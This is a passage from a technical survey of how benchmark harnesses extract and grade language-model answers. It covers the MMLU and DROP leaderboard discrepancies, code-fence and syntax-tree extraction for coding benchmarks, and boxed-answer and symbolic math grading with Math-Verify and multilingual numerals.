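Two episodes in 2023 made these problems widely known, though neither involved a math or code benchmark. The first concerned MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, compared three programs for the same benchmark:

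- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM required the model's most likely next token to be the correct letter, so a model lost the point if it preferred some other word.
- The version of lm-evaluation-harness then in use compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

All three put five worked examples before each question, partly to make answers other than the four letters less likely. The scores still differed:

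| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked first of these four models under lm-evaluation-harness and third under the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored close to chance under the other programs, scored about 7 points higher under the harness. The harness's developers and volunteers then changed its MMLU code to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face began updating the leaderboard.

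Later that year Hugging Face added GSM8K and DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard. DROP is a reading benchmark whose questions require some counting or arithmetic. It gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, yet most models scored below 10 out of 100. A user on the discussion page *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* pointed to a reply in which Mistral 7B gave the correct answer, 10, and then began a new passage in the style of the prompt's examples.

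Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP traced the low scores to two faults. The cleaning code split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the line break and the next word as one item. The code converted the reference answer to "10.0" but didn't recognize the combined item as a number. A later cleaning step separated the "10", which didn't match "10.0".

The other fault was the use of a single period as a stop string. It cut 12.25 down to 12, and none of the models that Hugging Face examined got a decimal answer right. It also let other replies run too long. Better models copied the layout of the worked examples, so after their answer they started writing the next passage and continued until the first period. The extra words lowered their scores, and some strong models scored below weak ones as a result.

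Hugging Face re-scored the stored DROP outputs by cutting each at its first line break, and the new scores agreed well with the models' scores on other benchmarks. But re-scoring couldn't restore the digits that the stop string had cut off. A full fix required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the whole update had already taken eight years of GPU time. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. The harness had followed the benchmark's official scoring code closely, so other evaluators who trusted that code could have had the same problem.

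## Extracting code from chat-style answers (2023–2026)

The first code harnesses treated whatever the model wrote as the rest of the program, which doesn't work for typical chat model replies. Given an unfinished function, a chat model usually writes an introductory sentence, opens a code fence, repeats the function from its first line, closes the fence, and then explains the code or shows how to call it. This format helps human readers, but much of the reply isn't valid Python.

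Stop strings cause the worst errors. Codex's stop strings included a new line beginning with `def`. In a chat reply, the first such line is usually the start of the answer, so the harness stops the model before it writes the function. Re-scoring can't recover the function because it isn't in the stored output.

The repeated signature does less harm. A HumanEval prompt ends with a docstring, and Python accepts a function that contains only a docstring. If the reply defines the whole function again below the prompt, Python uses the later definition. But if the harness also inserts a missing first indentation, as NAVER Cloud did for models that had only been pretrained, it would indent the repeated `def` line but not the body below it, and Python would report an error.

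### One reply, four extractors

Suppose a chat model answers HumanEval's `incr_list` problem like this:

````text
Here is a solution with a small helper:

```python
from typing import List

def add_one(x):
    return x + 1

def incr_list(l: List[int]):
    return [add_one(x) for x in l]
```

You can try it like this:

```python
print(incr_list([1, 2, 3]))
```
````

A harness can run this reply raw, delete the fence lines, take one of the fenced blocks, or parse the text and keep only the target function and the code it needs. The results differ, although the function is correct:

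| Extractor | What the harness tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reply raw | Everything | Syntax error in the first sentence |
| Delete the fences | Both sentences and all the code | Syntax error in the first sentence |
| Take the first fenced block | The import, `add_one` and `incr_list` | Passes |
| Take the last fenced block | The `print` call | Fails, because nothing defines `incr_list` |
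| Parse and keep the target | The import, `add_one` and `incr_list` | Passes |

Deleting the code fences works only if the model writes no prose. A harness that extracts a single block instead has to pick the right one. Taking the last block suits a model that drafts a solution and then corrects it, but not one that ends with a usage example. Joining all the blocks would also pass here, but would fail if one contained a shell command or sample output.

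### Keeping the target function with a syntax tree

The parsing approach became widely known through EvalPlus, a harness that adds many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. According to its documentation, generated text may include lines of natural language or incomplete extra code, so EvalPlus provides a tool called `sanitize` to clean it. A second tool checks which samples are valid Python before and after cleaning, so users can see how many failures come from syntax alone.

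A July 2024 adaptation on Hugging Face, which credits EvalPlus's `sanitize` file, shows how the method works:

1. It splits the reply into lines and tries every run of two or more consecutive lines. It keeps the run that parses as valid Python and has the most non-blank lines.
2. It builds a syntax tree of that run and looks only at the top level, meaning code that isn't inside a function or class.
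3. It collects all imports, classes and simple assignments, and every function that contains a `return` statement. If a name appears twice, it keeps the first definition.
4. It lists the names that each definition mentions. Starting from the target function, it follows these names to the helpers, then to the helpers' own helpers, until it finds nothing new.
5. It writes out the imports and the definitions it reached, and discards everything else.

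The reply above has 17 lines, so the first step tries 136 runs. It selects the run from the import to the last line of `incr_list`, which has five non-blank lines. The resulting tree has one import and two functions. The method keeps both functions because `incr_list` mentions `add_one`. Code fences need no special handling, because a line of backticks isn't valid Python and so ends a run.

The `return` rule is useful when a harness joins the prompt to an answer that repeats the prompt's function. The prompt's copy contains only a docstring and no `return`, so the method skips it and keeps the complete copy.

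The number of runs grows with the square of the reply's length, so a 400-line reply has almost 80,000. NVIDIA's adaptation, also on Hugging Face, therefore reads only the first 100 lines, as Peng and colleagues' harness does. This is safe for short answers, but if a model writes a long explanation first, all of its code can fall after the cutoff.

EvalPlus 0.3.1, released in October 2024, generates, cleans and tests answers with a single command. It uses different prompts for base and chat models. When it runs a model locally, it treats the model as a chat model by default if the model comes with a chat template. Some base models also come with a template, so EvalPlus evaluates them in chat mode unless the user adds an option to prevent it.

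### Where the method loses correct code

The first step keeps one unbroken run of lines, so it can't combine code from several blocks. If a model puts the helper `add_one` in one block, writes a sentence, and puts the target function `incr_list` in the next, the method keeps only the longer block. If that is the `incr_list` block, the function crashes when it calls the missing `add_one`.

A long usage example can cause the harness to discard the answer. If the reply above ended with six `print` calls instead of one, those six lines would be the longest valid run. The later steps would find no definition of `incr_list`, and the harness would test an empty program. A harness that joins the prompt to the reply before cleaning runs a similar risk, because the prompt's signature and docstring are valid Python and may be longer than the model's solution.

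The filters in the third step can also remove code that the target needs. Suppose a target function uses all of the following:

```python
squares = []
for n in range(100):
    squares.append(n * n)

def swap(a, i, j):
    a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]

@lru_cache(None)
def ways(n):
    return 1 if n < 2 else ways(n - 1) + ways(n - 2)
```

The 2024 adaptation keeps only the first line. It drops the loop because a loop is neither a definition nor an assignment, so `squares` stays empty. It drops `swap` because that function changes a list in place and returns nothing. It drops `ways` because its parser, tree-sitter, gives functions with a decorator (the line starting with `@`) a separate type that the adaptation doesn't handle. The target function then crashes or computes a wrong answer, and the score doesn't show that the original program worked.

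NVIDIA's version uses Python's built-in parser, which treats a decorated function like any other, so it would keep `ways` but still lose the loop and `swap`. The two versions also handle repeated definitions differently. If a model writes a slow `incr_list` and then a faster one in the same block, the 2024 adaptation tests the slow one, while NVIDIA's tests the fast one, which is the one Python would use. Two papers that both report extracting code with a syntax tree could therefore have tested different programs.

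These losses are probably rare on HumanEval, where one short function usually solves the problem. They should matter more on contest problems, whose solutions often include helper functions and precomputed tables.

### Unclosed and nested fences

Extractors that look for fences can fail in a different way, when a model leaves a fence unclosed or puts one fenced block inside another. A simple search pattern that needs both an opening and a closing fence finds nothing if the closing fence is missing, so the harness records an empty answer even if the code is complete.

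*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) includes LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, in its evaluation. The harness takes the last closed code block that isn't empty. If the model opened a final block without closing it, the harness also tries the text after that fence as a fallback.

Nested fences are harder to parse. Under CommonMark, a widely used Markdown specification, a closing fence must use the same character as the opening fence, be at least as long, and have nothing else on its line. If a model wraps its whole reply in a block labeled `markdown`, with a Python block inside, and uses three backticks throughout, the backticks meant to end the Python block end the outer one instead. An extractor that takes the first block then gets any introductory text, the inner opening fence and the code, which together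 aren't valid Python. Using four backticks for the outer fence would prevent this.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, measured Markdown fence errors in nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main part of their test, 38.0% of complete replies had acceptable content but faulty fences. The prompts asked for Markdown documents with code examples, many asked the model to display raw Markdown source, and a third required a fence around the entire reply, so the figure is not an error rate for HumanEval. Lee and Kang also counted cases in which the fences balanced but the outer one was too short to be safe.

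The more natural prompts didn't mention an outer fence, but models still added one in 37% of replies. Between 40% and 55% of replies had some fence error, depending on how much nesting the prompt called for. Changing the outer fence from backticks to tildes helped more than simplifying the document, raising the share of replies with correct fences from 7.2% to 37.0%. The main difficulty therefore seems to be that the inner and outer fences use the same three characters.

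Some models put a fenced example inside a Python function's docstring. A simple pattern that ends at the next three backticks then cuts the function off inside the docstring. The syntax-tree method avoids this because it parses those backticks as part of a string.

### CodeTransBenchmark: four extractors on the same outputs

The largest published comparison of code extractors is in *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight older open models on translating short Go, Java and Python programs into other languages. The models included Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Codestral (Mistral AI's model for code). Three were "Dolphin" models, versions of Mistral, Mixtral and Phi-2 further trained on data that included code. A translation counted as correct if it compiled, ran and gave the expected output on every test.

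The prompt contained a worked example, told the model to put its translation in a code block labeled with the target language, and ended by opening that block. Kowalczuk and colleagues then graded each model's stored translations with four extractors:

- The baseline deletes the fences and keeps everything else.
- A second extractor also deletes lines that begin with known openings of explanations.
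- The strict extractor assumes that the model followed the format. It puts the prompt's opening fence back in front of the reply and takes the code inside the resulting block.
- Their own extractor, Flexible Extraction, scores each line to decide whether it is code, and repairs missing or unbalanced fences.

A line gains a point for each programming keyword or operator, for ending in a semicolon or for being indented, and further points for names in styles such as `snake_case`. It loses points for bullets and numbering, and loses 20 if it starts like an explanation. The large penalty is necessary because English shares words with programming languages. For example, "Here is a solution with a small helper" contains the Python keywords "is" and "with".

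These are the resulting percentages of correct translations:

| Model | Delete fences | Delete fences and known openings | Assume the format | Flexible Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 22.71 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |
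| Phi-3-mini | 8.86 | 8.86 | 0.00 | 9.75 |
| Mistral | 4.13 | 7.52 | 0.16 | 8.51 |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 2.98 | 3.77 |

Codestral gains 32.6 points between the first column and the last. With 4,196 translations per model, that is about 1,370 working programs that the baseline marked wrong. More than half of Codestral's successful translations came with explanatory text, and deleting only the code fences left that text in the program. Codestral scores slightly below Dolphin-Mixtral under the baseline but leads it by almost 29 points under Flexible Extraction.

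Llama 3 and Dolphin-Phi-2 also swap ranks. Llama 3 scores 0.00% and Dolphin-Phi-2 scores 2.98% with the strict extractor, but they score 17.91% and 3.77% with Flexible Extraction. The prompt had already opened the code block, so the strict extractor treated the response as code from its first line. Models such as Llama 3 often began with a remark, which became the first line of the extracted program and kept it from compiling. A score of exactly zero for a model that can clearly do the task is therefore a reason to suspect the harness.

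The strict extractor penalized all four models without special training on code, which makes such training look more valuable than it is. Dolphin-Mixtral scores 19.9 points above Mixtral under that extractor, but 4.4 points above it under Flexible Extraction. The gap between Dolphin-Mistral and Mistral shrinks from 21.1 points to 14.2. Both Dolphin models are better at the task, but part of their apparent advantage came from starting the reply with code.

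Prompt changes had smaller effects in the same study. Dolphin-Mistral's score rose from 17.15% with a minimal prompt to 22.66% with the one containing the worked example. For most models, scores with the two more detailed prompts differed by about one point.

Flexible Extraction gives every model its highest score. For code, when a change of extractor raises a score, the new score is usually more accurate, because a badly extracted program almost never passes a set of tests by accident, whereas a loose math extractor can pick up the reference number by luck. The choice of code extractor therefore mostly affects how many correct answers get credit.

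Kowalczuk and colleagues report an average improvement of about 53% relative to the baseline, but Codestral alone accounts for more than half of the points gained. They also designed the line scores after studying how these models format their output, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on other models. Extraction may still be causing some failures. Even with Flexible Extraction, 69% of Mistral's translations didn't compile. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute high rates like this to a weak command of the target language's syntax, but prose left in the extracted code would also cause compile errors.

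### Models that write fences without being chat models

Problems with code fences aren't limited to chat models. In *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025) tested Dream 7B Base and LLaDA 8B Base, two masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in any order. The harness ran the models' HumanEval outputs directly, and Dream scored around 8% below its developers' published figure.

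The gap arose because Dream sometimes put its function inside a code block, and the harness counted those answers as failures. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues extracted the function from Dream's outputs, the gap fell to less than 2%. If both figures are percentage points, the gap shrank from about 13 problems to about three.

They used this step only for Dream on HumanEval and ran the standard scripts directly on all other outputs. This doesn't affect their conclusions, because they compared different ways of sampling from the same model and graded them all alike. It would matter to anyone using the paper to compare Dream with LLaDA, because they extracted code only from Dream's outputs.

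The habit may have come from Dream's earlier training. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) notes that Dream 7B Base began as a Qwen2.5 model that wrote text from left to right, and its developers then continued training it as a diffusion model. LLaDA 8B Base was trained as a diffusion model from the start.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared diffusion models before and after fine-tuning them to notice and correct their own mistakes. The fine-tuned models had learned to put Markdown fences around their code, and scoring the raw output made them look worse. The paper's appendix therefore reports scores both for the raw output and with the fences removed.

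Raw scoring can hide or even reverse the effect of training in such a comparison. Suppose a model writes correct programs for 40% of the problems both before and after training, but afterwards puts a quarter of its answers in fences, regardless of whether they are right. A harness that can't parse fences would report a drop from 40% to 30%. This is the opposite of the Dolphin case, where training taught a format that the strict extractor happened to expect.

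Removing code fences corrects only the part of a score drop that the fences caused. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their training made the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA better at writing programs from scratch. They found that a much smaller model improved at this task on HumanEval but not on MBPP.

### Code inside JSON

Some harnesses avoid code fences by asking for a structured reply, usually a JSON object with the program stored as a string. JSON doesn't allow literal line breaks inside a string, so the model has to write each one as `\n`, which the JSON parser turns back into a line break.

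Models sometimes escape the line break twice:

```json
{"solution": "def f(x):\\n    return x + 1"}
```

A doubly escaped newline (`\\n`) is valid in a JSON string, so the parser reports no error. The parser reads the two backslashes as one literal backslash and returns the whole program as a single line, with a visible `\n` where the line break should be, which Python rejects. The error affects any program longer than one line, so it can reduce a score to nearly zero. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) reports near-zero pass rates when the harness doesn't correct it.

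Correcting this by replacing every remaining `\n` with a line break can damage good code. A correctly escaped program may contain `"\n".join(rows)`, and the replacement would split that string across two lines, causing a syntax error. A safer harness would make the replacement only if the program doesn't parse without it.

For JSON replies, the harness used by Jadhav and colleagues first tries a normal JSON parser, then searches for the expected key, then tries to repair the JSON, and finally treats the reply as plain text. For XML replies, it looks for the expected tags and converts codes such as `&lt;` back into ordinary characters. It records which method worked for each reply, so researchers can separate formatting failures from programming failures.

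They tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, EvalPlus's version of HumanEval with more tests, and varied the reply format along with other parts of the prompt. The table gives average pass@1 for each format:

| Model | No required format | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

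GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points lower with JSON than with XML, a difference of about 11 problems. The model wrote new programs for each format, so the difference reflects changes in the programs as well as any remaining extraction errors.

The result for o3-mini, a reasoning model, is harder to trust. It scored 59.8% when the prompt had no added instructions, but averaged 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format gives the model a template that complements its hidden reasoning, but failed code extraction seems at least as likely an explanation. Every prompt with an added instruction scored at least 77%, even when the addition was only a role or a note that the task was urgent. Without one, the prompt was little more than the unfinished function, and o3-mini may have replied in a form that the extractor couldn't use. Re-scoring those replies with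 a second extractor would help settle the question.

### When repair goes too far

The steps described so far only find the model's program or undo the way the reply encoded it. Some harnesses also change the program before testing it. Hosseini and colleagues allow fallback rules that recover code already in the reply or adapt how the tests call it, but not rules that repair the solution itself. Several common repairs are close to the boundary between recovering code and changing the solution, and each should be judged separately.

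**Adding a missing signature.** *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an MBPP answer contains the expected first line of the function and inserts it at the top if it doesn't. The stated aim is to keep small formatting problems from hiding a model's reasoning ability. There is a strong case for this repair on HumanEval, where the original task was to write only the function body.

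The case for this repair is weaker on MBPP, where working out the function's name and arguments from the assertions is part of the task, so the model gets credit for work that the harness did. The repair can complete an answer that consists of an indented function body, but it can't fix a whole function with the wrong name. If the model defined `remove_occurrences` where the tests call `remove_Occ`, the inserted line would sit above another `def` line at the left margin, and Python would report an error.

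**Adding imports.** Yeom and colleagues also load libraries such as `math` and `collections` before they run the program. Some HumanEval prompts start with an import line, and a chat model may leave it out when it repeats the function. Restoring that line is fair because the prompt already supplied it. Loading libraries that the prompt did not import is more generous, because a program that uses `math.sqrt` without importing `math` would otherwise crash. The missing import is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the problem, but pass@1 is supposed to measure whether the program works.

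**Replacing characters.** NVIDIA's extractor converts tabs to spaces and standardizes line endings before it looks for code. Standardizing line endings is easy to justify, since they vary between operating systems and have nothing to do with the model's solution. Converting tabs is harder to justify, because it can change whether a program runs and what it does. Python raises an error when code mixes tabs and spaces inconsistently, so the conversion can make a broken program run. In mixed code, the number of spaces substituted for each tab can also determine whether a line belongs inside a loop or after it. Repairing double-escaped line breaks is easier to defend than converting tabs, because the layout the model intended is usually obvious.

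Some LiveCodeBench problems expect a method inside a class called `Solution`. If a model writes an ordinary function instead, Hosseini and colleagues' harness wraps it in that class. This doesn't change the algorithm, and the class exists mainly so that the tests can call the code. But the prompt includes starter code and tells the model to use it, so a model that writes a separate function has ignored an instruction. The wrapper is reasonable if the score is meant to measure problem solving, but too generous if it is meant to measure whether the answer can be used as submitted.

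Kowalczuk and colleagues rename the main class in Java translations to match the file name. This is easier to justify than the `Solution` wrapper. Java requires a public class to have the same name as its file, but the harness sets the file name, so a mismatch isn't the model's mistake. If their harness finds no public or main class to rename, it marks the translation wrong.

When Hosseini and colleagues' harness recovers more than one version of a program, it marks the answer correct if any version passes. This keeps the model from losing credit because the extractor picked the wrong version. But it also means the harness uses the tests to choose the answer, which a user without those tests couldn't do. This rarely credits a wrong program if the tests are thorough, but if they are weak, each extra version is another chance to pass by luck. Hosseini and colleagues applied the same procedure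 to the original models and to every method they compared, so no method had its own fallback rules.

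## Reading boxed answers and comparing mathematical expressions (2025–2026)

By 2025, several popular model families had been trained to put final answers in `\boxed{}` and often did so regardless of the format the prompt requested, so graders that looked only for a set phrase missed many of these answers. A math grader must find the answer and then compare it with the reference. Either step can fail on a correct reply, and the score alone doesn't show which one failed.

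### Finding the box

LaTeX uses braces for many things besides boxes, so the end of a box is harder to find than its start. Suppose a reply ends like this:

```
The probability is $\boxed{\frac{3}{8}}$.
```

A search pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts `\frac{3`. A pattern that runs to the last closing brace on the line works here, but it takes in too much if the sentence goes on to mention a set such as `\{1,2\}`. A reliable parser counts braces instead:

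```python
def last_box(text):
    opening = r"\boxed{"
    start = text.rfind(opening)
    if start == -1:
        return None
    begin = start + len(opening)
    depth = 1
    for i in range(begin, len(text)):
        if text[i] == "{":
            depth += 1
        elif text[i] == "}":
            depth -= 1
            if depth == 0:
                return text[begin:i]
    return None
```

This returns `\frac{3}{8}`. It returns nothing if the length cap cut the reply off inside the box. It also fails if the box contains an unmatched large left brace, like those used in front of systems of equations, because the brace count never returns to zero.

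The function takes the last box in the reply. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, does the same in its MATH-500 grader. Neither the first nor the last box is always the right choice:

| What the model does | First box | Last box |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes an intermediate result, then the final answer | Wrong text | Right text |
| Answers, then invents and solves another problem | Right text | Wrong text |
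| Boxes the two solutions 3 and −3 separately | Only 3 | Only −3 |

If there is no box, many graders fall back on other patterns. The grader in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) looks for a box, then a phrase such as "The answer is", then a code block, and then applies task-specific rules. It also checks that the extracted text isn't just a number repeated from the question. Srivastava and colleagues developed this sequence of steps by studying more than 5,000 replies, and they report that extraction succeeds 98.7% of the time.

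A fallback chain can grade one model mostly by a strict rule and another mostly by a loose one. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) counted which pattern found each GSM8K answer. For Tülu-3-8B, 99.9% of the answers came from the hash marks that the prompt asked for. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% did, and 76.3% came from the last number in the reply. The chain found an answer in nearly every reply from both models.

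### How Math-Verify works

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used open-source grader that handles both jobs. It works in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** It tries a list of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, it starts with the last match. It keeps the first candidate that it can convert in the next stage.
2. **Conversion.** It tidies the LaTeX, removes units, and turns the text into an object in SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra. A fraction becomes a number, and `\{1,3\} \cup \{2,4\}` becomes a set with four members.
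3. **Comparison.** It first checks whether the two answers match as text or have the same structure. For numbers and formulas, it then checks whether they agree to a set precision or whether their difference simplifies to zero. It compares sets, intervals and matrices with their own rules.

If the grader can't convert the last candidate answer, it tries another one, which could be an intermediate result. A conversion failure can therefore look like an extraction error in the output.

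Two papers that both name Math-Verify may also have graded by different rules, because its settings can be changed. By default, Math-Verify reads LaTeX only inside delimiters such as dollar signs or a box. Hugging Face recommends asking the model to box its answer and giving boxes the highest priority. It advises against searching for multiple-choice letters alongside other patterns, because the grader may pick up a stray "A" from the text. For use as a training reward, it recommends switching off some repairs of malformed LaTeX, so that the model has to write valid answers.

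The software installed on a machine can also change how answers are compared. A MATH reward function in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library checks for symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise, it strips leading and trailing whitespace and compares the answers as strings. The same training script could therefore accept 0.5 as a match for 1/2 on one computer and reject it on another.

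### Re-evaluating 3,751 models

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the math grader on its Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-evaluated every model ever submitted, 3,751 in all. The leaderboard used the 1,324 hardest problems from the MATH test set, with five worked examples in the prompt. The old grader required the Minerva answer sentence and then tried to convert the answer with SymPy, so it already had a form of symbolic comparison. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at all three stages:

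| Stage | Answer | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 5, in a box in the middle of a sentence | Found nothing | 5 |
| Extraction | 7/9, at the end of an ordinary sentence | Found nothing | 7/9 |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The whole equation |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Failed | The two intervals |
| Comparison | 0.333333 for 1/3 | Unequal | Equal |
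| Comparison | k = 1 for 1 | Unequal | Equal |

The equation in the third row describes a plane. The old grader's result, 0, is what the Minerva rule leaves, since it keeps only the text after the last equals sign. That rule works for `x = 5`, but it removes essential content when the answer is itself an equation. If a harness cleans the reference in the same way, the rule could also mark wrong answers as correct, because every equation that ends in "= 0" would match every other.

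With Math-Verify, the average model solved 61 more problems, a rise of 4.66 points. Gains varied widely between model families, with scores more than doubling for Qwen models and almost tripling for DeepSeek models. Hugging Face attributes the DeepSeek result to the old grader's inability to read boxed answers, which those models normally gave. It had started investigating because Qwen models scored far below their developers' own figures.

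As a result, NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top of the math ranking, and models derived from Qwen filled nearly all the places just below. On the overall leaderboard, which averages several benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Algebra and prealgebra scores improved most, by 8.27 and 6.93 points. Hugging Face attributes this to answers in these subjects often being sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. This explanation seems incomplete, since prealgebra problems rarely involve matrices. Models also tend to solve more problems in these two subjects than in the others, so there were probably more correct answers for a better grader to recover.

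### One set of replies, three scores

The leaderboard results don't show how many points came from extracting answers and how many from comparing them. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a May 2026 blog post, separates the two better by grading the same replies from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with three scorers.

In the post, "base" means only that the models had not yet been trained with CRISP, the author's own method. They are Qwen3's thinking-mode models, which write long reasoning before the solution and had already learned to box their answers.

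The prompt asked for a last line that began with "Answer:". The models often ended with a box and left that line out. The post grades eight replies to each problem in three ways:

- Scorer A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters, cleans the text after it, and compares that text with the reference as a string.
- Scorer B does the same, but reads the box if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- Scorer C runs Math-Verify on the whole reply, with its default extraction.

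These are the resulting accuracies:

| Model | Benchmark | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

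For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the post attributes 59.60 points (2,384 of 4,000 replies) to reading boxes and 18.20 points (728 replies) to symbolic equivalence. Only Math-Verify accepted answers such as 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and 1/2 in parentheses. One more cleaning rule could have handled the parentheses without any algebra.

The 18.20 points probably include some gain from extraction, because scorer C also finds answers in its own way. AIME gives a rough check. Its answers are all whole numbers, so symbolic comparison is almost never needed, yet moving from scorer B to C still adds 1.3 to 3.3 points. The much larger gain on MATH-500 must come mostly from comparison. The split between box reading and symbolic comparison also depends on which is added first. Symbolic comparison would have added less if it had come before box reading, because scorer A finds so few answers to compare.

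The choice of scorer also changes which model scores higher on MATH-500. Qwen3-14B leads by 16.5 points under scorer A, but Qwen3-8B leads by 6.4 points under B and 1.8 under C. Qwen3-14B's lead under A is mostly due to following the requested format, since it wrote the "Answer:" line more often.

### Three verdicts on the same training

CRISP trains a model to write shorter solutions by imitating its own behavior under an instruction to be concise. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's typical MATH-500 reply had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050. The model had also picked up a plainer style, with less LaTeX and more "Answer:" lines. The scorers disagreed on what had happened to accuracy:

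| Scorer | Qwen3-8B before | After | Change | Qwen3-14B before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.12 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.82 |
| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.53 |

A method for shortening replies appears to improve math performance dramatically under scorer A but harm it slightly under scorer C. However, with its default settings, scorer C can read a plain "Answer: 12" but cannot read an answer such as "north" or the letter B unless it is in a box or other LaTeX delimiters. The trained models wrote more answers that scorer C could not read for this reason.

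A fourth scorer therefore also takes the text after "Answer:", puts it in a box and runs Math-Verify again. A reply counts as correct if either pass accepts it. This recovered 129 of 4,000 replies from the trained Qwen3-8B and 219 from the trained Qwen3-14B, raising their scores to about 96.2% and 96.5%. It added at most 0.73 points to the models' scores before training. Under this scorer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by less than a point with training, while Qwen3-14B's rose by one to two points. The fourth scorer seems the fairest for measuring mathematical ability, since it accepts both the format in the prompt and the one the models had learned earlier.

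The post recommends using the same scorer for every row of a comparison. This is necessary but not enough, because training can change how often a scorer marks a model's correct answers as correct. Each row of the table above uses one scorer before and after training, and the measured changes still range from a gain of 66 points to a loss of 3.

### Decimal commas and Bengali numerals

Extractors can also favor one language over another. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, and researchers use it to test whether models reason equally well in all of them. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined an extractor from the data-science site Kaggle. It looks for the word for "answer" in the relevant language, deletes all commas and takes the last number. If that number contains a period, it also removes any zeros at the end. This is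 safe for English, but many languages use a comma as the decimal mark and a period or a space to separate thousands:

| Written answer | Intended value | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|
| `2,000` | Two thousand | 2000 |
| `2.000` | Two thousand | 2 |
| `2 000` | Two thousand | 000 |
| `12,00` | Twelve | 1200 |

Peter and colleagues replaced this with a function that takes the last number in the reply and treats two zeros after a comma or period as cents. The function works because every MGSM answer is a whole number, and they warn against using it unchanged on other tasks. They also converted Bengali digits to the 0–9 digits used in the reference answers.

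Changing only the extractor and keeping the original questions raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, a gain of 25 problems. DeepSeek V3 stayed at 91.2%, so its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 28 problems to three.

The new extractor reversed the ranking of two models on Bengali math. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, and its score rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. The smaller Gemma 3 12B rose from 74.0% to 80.8%.

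Extraction explained only part of the gap between languages. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English with the original extractor, and the new one reduced this to 7.6. Many of the remaining errors came from faulty questions. One German translation, for example, asked how many girls were in the Girl Scouts, while the English asked how many were not. After Peter and colleagues corrected such questions, the French gap fell to 1.2 points.

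### Wrong answers that get credit

Most of these changes raised scores, but a higher score doesn't prove that a grader is better, since a grader that accepted every answer would report 100%. Math-Verify's documentation presents its higher score on MATH as evidence of accuracy. It reports 13.28% with Math-Verify, 12.88% with Qwen's evaluator and 8.02% with a third evaluator. Showing that the extra credit is deserved requires an independent check of the answers.

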